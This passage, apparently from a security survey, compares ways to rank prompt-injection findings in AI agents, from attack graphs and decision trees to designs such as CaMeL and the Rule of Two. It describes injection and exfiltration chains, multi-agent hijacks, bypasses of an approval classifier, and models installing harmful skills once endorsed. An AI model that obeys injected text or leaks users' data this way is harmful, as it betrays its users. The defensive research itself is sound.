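
Other groups keep closer to the older methods. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) also guides a testing agent with a graph, but builds it with MulVAL, so every step traces back to a stated fact or rule. Dos Santos adds to the graph during the test and calculates the severity of a chain on demand. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that has language models write attack trees, then calculates a "reach probability" for every node. It starts with rough estimates for each step and lowers them when, for example, a step depends on technology that the scanner didn't find. However, it gives every precondition a fixed probability of 1. If a precondition is that the agent reads the attacker's email, the system treats that as certain, although a team would want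 to know how likely it is.

### Following data through an agent's tools

A simpler approach drops the probabilities and checks whether data could travel from an attacker to somewhere harmful. Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, introduced one version, called "toxic flow analysis", and previewed it in its scanner for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence that leads from instructions under an attacker's control to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. Each tool in the sequence may be working as intended. In EchoLeak, for example, an email carried the instructions, an employee's files held the sensitive data, and an automatically loaded image provided the way out.

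*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looks for such sequences by using a language model to sort tools by three abilities: bringing in outside content, reading private data and sending data over a network. An agent that has all three is a candidate. This is quick, but it will flag many useful agents that need to read the web, open files and send messages.

More detailed methods follow data through the program code from a source, where it enters, to a sink, where an operation could do harm. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) argues that a list of dangerous operations is only a starting point, and that the analyst also has to know whether the agent influences the operation, whether the data crosses a trust boundary and what protections apply. *ACaM* (2026) tracks secret and untrusted data separately, to determine both whether secrets can get out and whether untrusted text can get into the agent's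 memory or context. A web page is public, so a system that ranked data only by secrecy would lose track of the page's text once it was mixed with something confidential.

The analysis models safeguards as gates. *No Attack Required* (2026) counts a path from source to sink as a violation only if no gate, such as a request for confirmation, stands between them. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes a similar check for paths on which an agent could take a high-impact action before it has the evidence it needs. Both checks can find a missing approval step without running an attack. However, Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator showed that the effectiveness of a gate in the code depends on the person who operates it.

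A red team can also use a map of paths to choose what to test. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) traced 1,566 source-to-sink paths in 11 agents and generated a test for each. The sources were "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A finding from one of these tests already includes its path through the software, but someone still has to work out how a hostile skill would get installed.

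### Chains of harmless tools

In the largest test of this approach, *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for chains of tools that are dangerous only in combination. One example is an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool blocks dangerous commands but doesn't look inside files, so an attacker can put a forbidden command in a file and run the file. Neither tool calls the other in the code, so they are connected only because an agent or user may use one after the other.

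The system draws a graph of each server's tools. It connects two tools if the first could produce something the second uses or make the second possible. It then searches for paths of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a harmful operation. On 10,121 servers, it produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved more than one tool.

Zha and colleagues checked the reports from a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 124 of 150, including 19 of 20 chains. They also tried the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains alone, and this never reproduced the harm. A team that scored each tool separately would have missed all 19. Ordinary scanners did much worse on the same servers. For example, only 27 of 141 reports from the rule-based scanner Semgrep were real.

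Some of that precision came from discarding real findings. Without its filters, the system would have produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real. The filters removed 325 false reports and 44 real ones. That is probably a good trade-off for a team with more reports than it can read, but an attacker could still reach the 44 real findings that were removed.

A confirmed chain in this study does not show that an outsider could carry out the attack. Zha and colleagues assume the attacker can already get the tools to run, through prompts or directly. They confirmed each chain by calling the tools themselves, so they did not test whether a model would follow instructions in a hostile text. They also looked only at chains within a single server, while many agents connect to several. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of all chain reports but none of the reports in the sample, so the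 19 out of 20 result may not hold for the largest servers.

### Whether the agent takes the path

The missing quantity is the probability that an agent goes down a path that is open to it. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, make it explicit for combinations of skills:

Path risk = a × q

Here *a* is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given situation, and *q* is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. Both depend on the task, so two skills that are dangerous together in one task can be unconnected in another.

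Many paths that each carry a small risk can together make harm likely. Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one of an agent's N possible paths leads to harm as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the average risk per path. With 1,000 paths and an invented average risk of one in a thousand, that chance is about 63%. They present the formula as a rough accounting device and don't claim that real failures are independent.

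Their experiments measured the product of a and q directly in simulated environments. In one set of 150 cases, the first skill could only look things up and the second could only act. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the exact target that the first had found. An average of 1.4% of trials were harmful when only the second skill was available, compared with 33.6% when both were available and the request was neutrally worded.

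That average covers models with very different rates, including 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose from 4.4% for GPT-5.4 to 48.1% for its successor, GPT-5.5, so a developer who upgraded would have made the same path about eleven times as likely to end in harm without changing any skills.

The ranking of models also changed with the kind of path. In another experiment, the agent decided whether to install a harmful skill, which a separate review skill had endorsed in some trials. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 401 times without the endorsement but installed the skill all 401 times with it. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the endorsed skill 101 times. A success rate measured on one path through an agent can be badly wrong for another path in the same agent, and ATAG's scores depend on borrowing such rates.

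## Fourth view: sort findings with decision rules instead of numbers

A probability calculated from borrowed success rates can look far more exact than it is. Some researchers prefer not to calculate one. They have the team answer a few multiple-choice questions about each weakness and look up the answers in a table, which gives an action and sometimes a deadline.

### Why a decision instead of a score

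The best-known method of this kind is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) present it as a possible replacement for CVSS in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. Several of them, including Manion, had already criticised the CVSS formula.

"Decisions are not numbers," Spring and colleagues write. Sometimes a number leads straight to a decision, as when a child has a temperature of 105°F and the parents go to the hospital. CVSS scores are harder to use this way, because FIRST designed them to be accurate only to within half a point. Spring and colleagues estimate that a flaw scoring 8.9 is 60% "High" and 40% "Critical". A team that patches only critical flaws this week would skip it, even though a slightly different reading of the same facts would have made it critical.

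Spring and colleagues think that numbers are more useful when people have the data for a decision and agree on how to measure it, and that vulnerability management doesn't yet meet either condition. They reject Bayesian networks for this reason, although they rate them as transparent and explainable. Work on attack graphs gives their view some support. Two published methods of converting CVSS scores to probabilities gave results that differed more than fivefold for the same chain of flaws. It would be hard to set a deadline using a figure that uncertain.

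They also want evidence about attackers and the deployment to be central, whereas CVSS makes both optional. They looked for an adequate method rather than the best one, and they describe their decision trees as hypotheses that need testing.

### The tree for organisations that run the software

A company that writes software and a company that runs it face different decisions, so SSVC has a separate tree for each. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out the tree for organisations that run the software. It has four inputs:

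- Exploitation is "active" if there is reliable public evidence of real attacks. It is "public PoC" if a proof of concept is public or there is a well-known way to exploit the flaw, and otherwise "none".
- System exposure is "small" for a local program or a highly controlled network, "controlled" for a networked service with some restrictions, and "open" for a service on the internet that nobody can plausibly restrict, such as an email server.
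- Automatable is "yes" if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw.
- Human impact runs from "low" to "very high" and combines danger to people with damage to the organisation's essential work.

These inputs allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations, and each leads to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now. "Scheduled" means fixing the flaw during regular maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means fixing it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the fix, even if normal operations have to stop. The organisation rates each patch on each kind of system, so the same flaw can have different priorities on different systems.

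The exposure categories include a rough judgement of reachability. If an attacker has to exploit other flaws first, exposure is "controlled", or "small" if the chain of exploits is too long for anyone to plausibly carry out reliably. A defence counts only if it reliably interrupts the attack. A firewall rule can move a system from "open" to "controlled", but CERT/CC warns that this holds only until someone changes the rule.

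The table gives the outcomes for four flaws at each level of exposure.

| Flaw | Small | Controlled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, automatable, high impact | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public PoC, automatable, very high impact | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| No known exploit, automatable, low impact | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Active, not automatable, high impact | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |

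So a company might stop work to fix the first flaw on a public web server, but only pay some overtime to fix it on an internal one. Across the tree, exposure changes the outcome for 12 of the 24 combinations of the other inputs, and never by more than one step. Exploitation changes it for 23 of 24. Reachability therefore affects the outcome, but evidence of attacks affects it much more.

That is awkward for findings about agents, which seldom come with such evidence. A flaw can't be "immediate" until there is evidence that attackers are using it. If exploitation is "none", only one of the 24 combinations is "out-of-cycle", and it requires an open system, an automatable attack and very high impact. If the assessor decides that prompt injection is a well-known method, the finding counts as "public PoC" and four combinations qualify. CERT/CC wrote the definition of "public PoC" with ordinary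 software in mind, and it could be read either way.

Exposure is ambiguous for agents too. An assessor might have rated Copilot "controlled" based on who could log in to it, but would have rated it "open" based on who could email its users. For an agent, the relevant question is who can put text where the agent will read it.

### CISA's deadlines

CISA's June 2026 directive to US federal agencies applies the same idea with firmer consequences. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the 16 combinations of its four yes-or-no inputs. The last two columns below show how long an agency has to fix the flaw.

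| In KEV catalogue | Automatable | Attacker's control | System not exposed | System exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
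| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days, plus forensic check |

Exposure has more influence here than in the SSVC tree. It changes the deadline in six of the eight rows, and in the fourth row it shortens the deadline from 60 days to 3. This is a new approach for CISA, whose *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes an earlier tree with five inputs that did not include exposure.

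According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency publishes the answers to the other three questions for every CVE. Each organisation has to work out its own exposure. The deadline can also change if the facts change. For example, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change the time allowed.

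The weakness of this approach is that "exposed" means accessible to strangers over a public network, but attackers often arrive indirectly. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, by the security vendor Securin, objects that the directive judges one CVE at a time while attackers use several in sequence. In Singhal and Ou's example of a small company network, if neither server flaw were in the KEV catalogue, the web server would have a deadline of 14 or 3 days, and the database server behind it would have at least 60 days. Yet they calculated that an attacker was more than twice as likely to control the database server as the web server, because of the route through employees' workstations.

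The workstations would probably count as unexposed as well, since no stranger could connect to them. They were at risk because they fetched strangers' web pages, and an agent that reads email or searches the web is at risk in much the same way. SSVC handles this a little better, because "controlled" explicitly covers flaws that attackers reach through a chain.

### A draft tree for agents

CERT/CC has also drafted a decision tree to go with OWASP's AIVSS. In the January 2026 version of CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, the tree has three inputs with three values each, which makes 27 rows. That version was a staging page, and its introduction was still a placeholder.

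Exploitation has the same definition as in SSVC. Agentic impact level describes what the agent can do. A "copilot" works under human oversight and can't execute code, a "specialist" has considerable autonomy in one area, and a "prime mover" can direct other systems and modify its own logic. Systemic impact is "contained", "significant" or "critical", depending on how much of the organisation or the public a compromise would affect.

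Three of the rows show how the tree works.

| Exploitation | Agentic impact level | Systemic impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copilot | Contained | Defer |
| None | Prime mover | Critical | Immediate |
| Active | Copilot | Contained | Out-of-cycle |

The first row is the only one in the tree that ends in "defer". The second differs sharply from the SSVC tree, where nothing is "immediate" without evidence of attacks. A company that followed the draft would stop other work to fix a powerful agent even if no outsider could trigger the failure.

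System exposure isn't one of the inputs, so the tree directly accounts for reachability only through evidence of exploitation. If an assessor treats prompt injection as a well-known method, every injection finding counts as at least "public PoC", and none can be deferred. Of the tree's 27 rows, 19 end in "out-of-cycle" or "immediate", compared with 23 of 72 in the SSVC tree.

A later draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, derives the agent's level from three supporting tables. The one that comes closest to measuring exposure, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation*, rates an agent as "isolated" if it has no meaningful awareness of the outside world. Such an agent would be hard to attack through a web page, but the rating covers how the agent's surroundings affect its behaviour, not whether an attacker can write to anything it reads. According to Spektion, OWASP already offers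 a calculator that combines AIVSS with SSVC, so teams may start using rules like these before CERT/CC finishes them.

### How Microsoft and Google sort reports

Companies that sell AI products also need rules for deciding which reports from outside researchers count as security problems.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced one such set. A prompt injection is "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the injection is "Important". If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft handles the report as a content issue.

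Much of the sorting depends on the requirement that an attack affect another user. Someone who tricks a model into misbehaving in their own chat has no victim. Microsoft applies the same reasoning to poisoned training data, which is "Critical" if the model's output affects other people and "Low" if it affects only the attacker. EchoLeak in its final form would be "Critical" under these rules, and the early version that needed a click would be "Important". Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, but its classification doesn't explain how.

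Google's rules also began with realism. Its 2023 criteria drew on attacks that its red team considered "realistic for real-world adversaries", according to Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*. Google (2023) also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting a dangerous answer that is already online. This exclusion tests whether the AI product gives an attacker anything new, not whether the attacker can reach it.

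*How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for AI products. It pays up to $20,000 for a single flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* all have a victim other than the attacker. In one, planted text makes a Google Home device unlock a door. In another, an injection causes someone's email to be summarised and the summary sent to the attacker.

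Google sets further conditions for some attacks. A researcher who plants a phishing page on a Google site must show that the page persists and affects other users, and Google must consider it "a convincing attack vector", as Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its own restrictions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.

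Both companies therefore screen out attackers who can harm only themselves. Neither set of rules requires an estimate of how often an attack would reach its victim, so an injection that the agent reads every day can get the same rating as one it reads once a year.

### The Copilot dispute

In early 2026 the security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, which Microsoft said "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* says they included direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. HackingPassion, a personal blog, also lists a way around the file upload limits and the ability to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated space for running code.

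Some people saw the reports as describing known limitations of language models. Russell had a good answer, which was that Anthropic's Claude refused all the same attacks. But an avoidable weakness may pose no threat to other users. Microsoft's classification puts system prompt leaks out of scope whoever causes them, and commands run in a sandbox don't threaten other users unless the attacker can escape the sandbox or reach someone else's data from inside it. A week later, according to HackingPassion, Microsoft patched a different Copilot flaw that could expose a victim's files and conversation history after one click. Both decisions are consistent with Microsoft's rules.

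The rules look weaker when one finding helps an attacker exploit another. In Gandhi and colleagues' email responder, a team that dismissed the leaked instructions as harmless would have dismissed the first half of the attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* describes something similar in a real product. Researchers at the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about its own workings, and their chain of attacks also included a web page that could plant lasting instructions in a victim's Copilot memory. They reported the chain in December 2025, and Microsoft addressed it in mid-August 2026.

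### Hidden judgement and crowded categories

Critics can object that categories only hide the judgement that a probability would make visible. To choose between "controlled" and "small", an assessor has to decide whether an attack chain is too long to be plausible, which means estimating a probability without writing it down.

The reply is that people can see and dispute the judgements in a tree. Anyone who thinks a row should be "out-of-cycle" instead of "scheduled" can propose changing that row. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* encourages teams to relabel rows to reflect how much risk they accept, but to keep the definitions of the inputs fixed so that teams can still compare their reasoning. Formulas also contain judgements, such as the mitigation factors in AIVSS, but the effects of changing one are harder to see.

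This is persuasive about the rows, but less so about the inputs. Spring and colleagues want decisions to be "distinct and crisp", but a crisp decision can rest on a very uncertain answer. An agency that isn't sure whether strangers can reach a system might have 60 days or 3 days to fix a flaw, depending on which answer it chooses. A score would have changed less between the two answers.

The other complaint is that decision rules put too many findings in the same category. In the SSVC tree, 42 of the 72 rows end in "scheduled". Row counts don't measure how many real findings fall into each category, but a team sorting 300 findings into four categories is bound to have large groups, and the tree doesn't rank the findings within them.

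Defenders of decision rules can fairly answer that small differences between scores may not be real. If scores are accurate only to within half a point, findings scored 8.8, 8.9 and 9.0 are effectively tied, and the team might as well start with the easiest fix. But categories can also hide large differences. In Singhal and Ou's network, patching the workstations protected the database server much better than patching the web server did. With either patch, an attacker would still need a short chain of flaws, so the database server's exposure would probably be "controlled" both times, and the team couldn't tell from the decision tree which fix was better.

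## Fifth view: assume the injection succeeds and limit what it can reach

Probabilities and decision trees both depend on someone judging whether an attack would get through. For an agent, the hardest part to judge is whether the model will obey hostile text. Supporters of a fifth view assume that it will, and limit what it could then do. CVSS scorers also assume that the attack works, but only to rate the flaw.

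### Why treat compliance as certain

In SQL injection, a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models don't separate the two. A model only predicts the next piece of text, so there may never be a complete fix. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with few privileges can trick it into using its privileges for them. On this view, developers should assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

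Filters make each attempt less likely to work, but attackers can keep trying. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to name prompt injection, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade" (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). If a filter independently stops each attempt with probability 0.95, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers can learn from their failures. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers who tuned their attacks to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* advises developers to limit the impact of successful attacks, because filtering inputs isn't enough.

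This view assigns a probability of 1 to the third of the five conditions for an indirect injection, that the model complies. It also assumes little protection from a filter that is itself a language model. The remaining questions are whether an attacker can write to something the agent reads, whether the agent has the necessary tool, and whether a fixed rule blocks the action. A developer can answer most of these by inspecting the system. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* did this for web browsers with built-in agents. The researchers stole data from one website through another in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They found that three rival products would also meet the preconditions for this attack if an injection succeeded.

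### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three abilities: accessing private data, reading text that an attacker may have written, and sending data out. An attacker can use injected text to make an agent with all three steal data. Snyk's toxic flows are the same three abilities arranged in sequence. Users can accidentally give an agent all three by connecting tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also be enough, as in Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

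Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent that can't read private data or outside text loses most of its usefulness. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting announced for organisations in February 2026 and offered to personal accounts from June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT in this mode reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker. The setting doesn't prevent a hostile page from distorting ChatGPT's answers.

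The trifecta covers only theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to agents that do other kinds of damage. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

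Meta gives the example of an email assistant targeted by a hostile message. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the message. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing to steal. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft. If the task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check.

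Willison welcomed the rule but soon pointed out, commenting online as simonw, that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, so Meta was wrong to label that pair "safe". Meta says the rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of an injection, and that developers still need other defences.

### Six designs for agents that read untrusted text

Counting properties treats the agent as a single unit, but a developer can be more precise by controlling which part of the agent sees the hostile text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs, most of which reduce the attacker's power but don't eliminate it.

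| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the text of an email that the plan includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get one document wrongly labelled |
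| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another with no tools reads the untrusted text | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence what the agent looks up |

The third column shows what remains of a finding after the redesign. Suppose an agent collects invoices from a folder and emails them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, one hostile file could make it send any document to anyone. With map-reduce, the attacker can only get the file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by uploading a fake invoice.

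### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the code-then-execute design into a full system called CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Willison explains CaMeL with an example in which a user asks for Bob's address to be found in their last email and a meeting reminder sent to him (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

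1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model never sees either.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two kinds of tag: where a value came from, and who may read it.
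5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy, for instance that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the list, it asks the user.

The tags and policies fix a weakness in the dual LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. Separating the two models stops a hostile email from adding steps to the plan, but the email can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

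CaMeL has gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a value depends on which branch the program takes, but the interpreter fails to tag that value. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that if a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, the planner can't write the program without reading the document.

Ordinary tasks also become harder because the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs used no security policies, so in a real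 deployment, blocked actions and requests for approval would probably reduce performance somewhat further.

In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding it would mean fewer completed tasks with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 gains nothing from CaMeL, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and stronger ones have beaten every leading model in other research.

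### What happens to a list of findings

Consider an invented list of findings for an email assistant.

| Source of the hostile text | What the agent does | Success rate | Route to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Sends private mail to a stranger | 60% | Mail to unknown recipients |
| Calendar invitation | Sends an attachment to a stranger | 4% | Mail to unknown recipients |
| Shared document | Leaks a password | 35% | Images loaded from the web |
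| Web page | Leaks a client's name | 2% | Images loaded from the web |
| Email | Gives a false summary | 50% | None needed |

A team that assumes the assistant will follow injected instructions would group these findings by the two routes they use. Limiting the assistant to approved recipients closes the route used by the first two, and blocking outside images closes the route used by the next two. It then doesn't matter whether an attacker could reword the invitation and raise its success rate from 4% to 40%. The same changes also block attacks through these routes that the red team never found. A team that ranked the findings by success rate would instead start with the first and leave the second and fourth until last.

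Vendors already fix many individual findings this way. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products with flaws of this type and says vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave. In July 2026, for example, a researcher showed that a web page could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it opened. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which removed the route without requiring the model to recognise a hostile page.

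The false summary stays on the list, because the agent needs no special permission to mislead its own user. Plan-based designs have the same limit. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant sends the day's schedule to the user's boss, and an injection in a calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient.

### Agents that need all three properties

Meta's email assistant is useful because it reads mail from strangers, has access to the user's private information and sends replies. Removing any of these would make it much less useful. Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent lets it see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without explanations or examples.

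Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these limits make agents less capable. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. A booking assistant, for example, doesn't need to run arbitrary code, so its users lose little if it can't.

Another answer is to apply the limits only part of the time or to only some data flows. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate outside. CaMeL lets one agent have all three properties and blocks only the combinations that its policies forbid. Google Cloud describes a looser version in Chrome, where a separate model blocks actions that don't match the user's goal. This checker receives only a description of the proposed action, which makes it harder for a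 web page to influence. But it is still a model, so its chance of making a mistake matters again.

### Approvals and tired people

When an agent does need all three properties, Meta's fallback is usually a person who approves each risky action. This can work poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

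Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that reviews each action, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the gap is large. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the classifier running. This result is the best argument against assuming that injections succeed, since a team whose agent resists almost every attack may see little reason to give up useful tools.

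The testers had tuned their attacks to an older model, and within weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the new default that worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Anthropic's data also suggest that human reviewers would be more useful for checking plans than single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Many of the plan rejections presumably had nothing to do with security, but they show that people read plans. A system that fixes its plan in advance, as CaMeL does, could ask users to consider the plan once instead of making many hurried decisions about single actions.

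### Routes that stay open

A developer who assumes the model will comply with an injection doesn't have to estimate how likely that is, but still has to find every route an attacker could use. In January 2026, researchers showed that Anthropic's Cowork agent could leak files even though it could contact only approved websites, because one of those sites was Anthropic's own file storage service, where an attacker could also have an account. In May, others found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, a seemingly harmless ability that could leak data when the user opened a message that loaded an outside image. The earlier EchoLeak attack also sent data out through an image.

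Protecting each agent separately can also leave a route for attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and still hijacked it. Hostile text from a database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data. The coordinator copied it into a request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The researchers prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, as long as the agents can pass on what they read. Their fix sends data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't see. With this fix, no attack in their test succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

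### The queue during a redesign

Redesigning an agent can take months, and its owner has to decide what to do about the open findings in the meantime. The Rule of Two doesn't show which agent to deal with first, because every agent with all three properties fails it equally. David C's worst-case test works better because a team can compare what a stranger could do with each agent's tools and start with the agent that can move money.

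The help page for OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also ranks actions by risk, for administrators who want to keep some apps connected. Any action in an untrusted app is high risk, and so is an action in a trusted app if a stranger might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is medium risk, as is writing something that only trusted people can see. This ranking would put the invented email assistant's mail to unknown recipients near the top. But it covers only leaks, so deleting the user's own files would count as medium risk.

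Neither ranking separates findings that share a route, which doesn't matter once the route is closed. Until then, the team may want to filter out the texts most likely to work, and to choose them it must estimate how often the model complies with each. Supporters of this view would accept a filter as a stopgap, but they would object if the team used the invitation's 4% success rate as a reason to leave the route open.

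## Does a red team's success rate predict a real attacker's?

The invitation's 4% is the share of test attacks that succeeded under the tester's conditions, not the chance that a stranger's calendar invitation would hijack the assistant. A real attacker may do worse, because testers often supply access and information that an outsider lacks, or better, by making more attempts and learning from the ones that fail.

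### What the rate averages over

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, gives several success rates for indirect prompt injections with the extra safeguards switched off.

| Task | Attacker | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated, tuned on the same 14 test cases | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | Professional red teamers' attacks, first made against an older model | 2.64% |
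| Coding | Automated, trained on the same 40 scenarios | 9.26% |
| Coding | The same tool, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 56.87% |

The highest rate is about 800 times the lowest. The coding figures include responses from both Fable 5.1 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter for hacking-related requests passed most of the work to Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

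A red team's success rate estimates a probability. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this probability is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are comparable only if these specifications match well enough and both tests measured the outcome accurately.

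One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on a model from Meta, in which the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer method got 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. A request that works only once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. They also gave a smaller version of the model 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each and with its randomness turned up. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, although a different program judged the answers.

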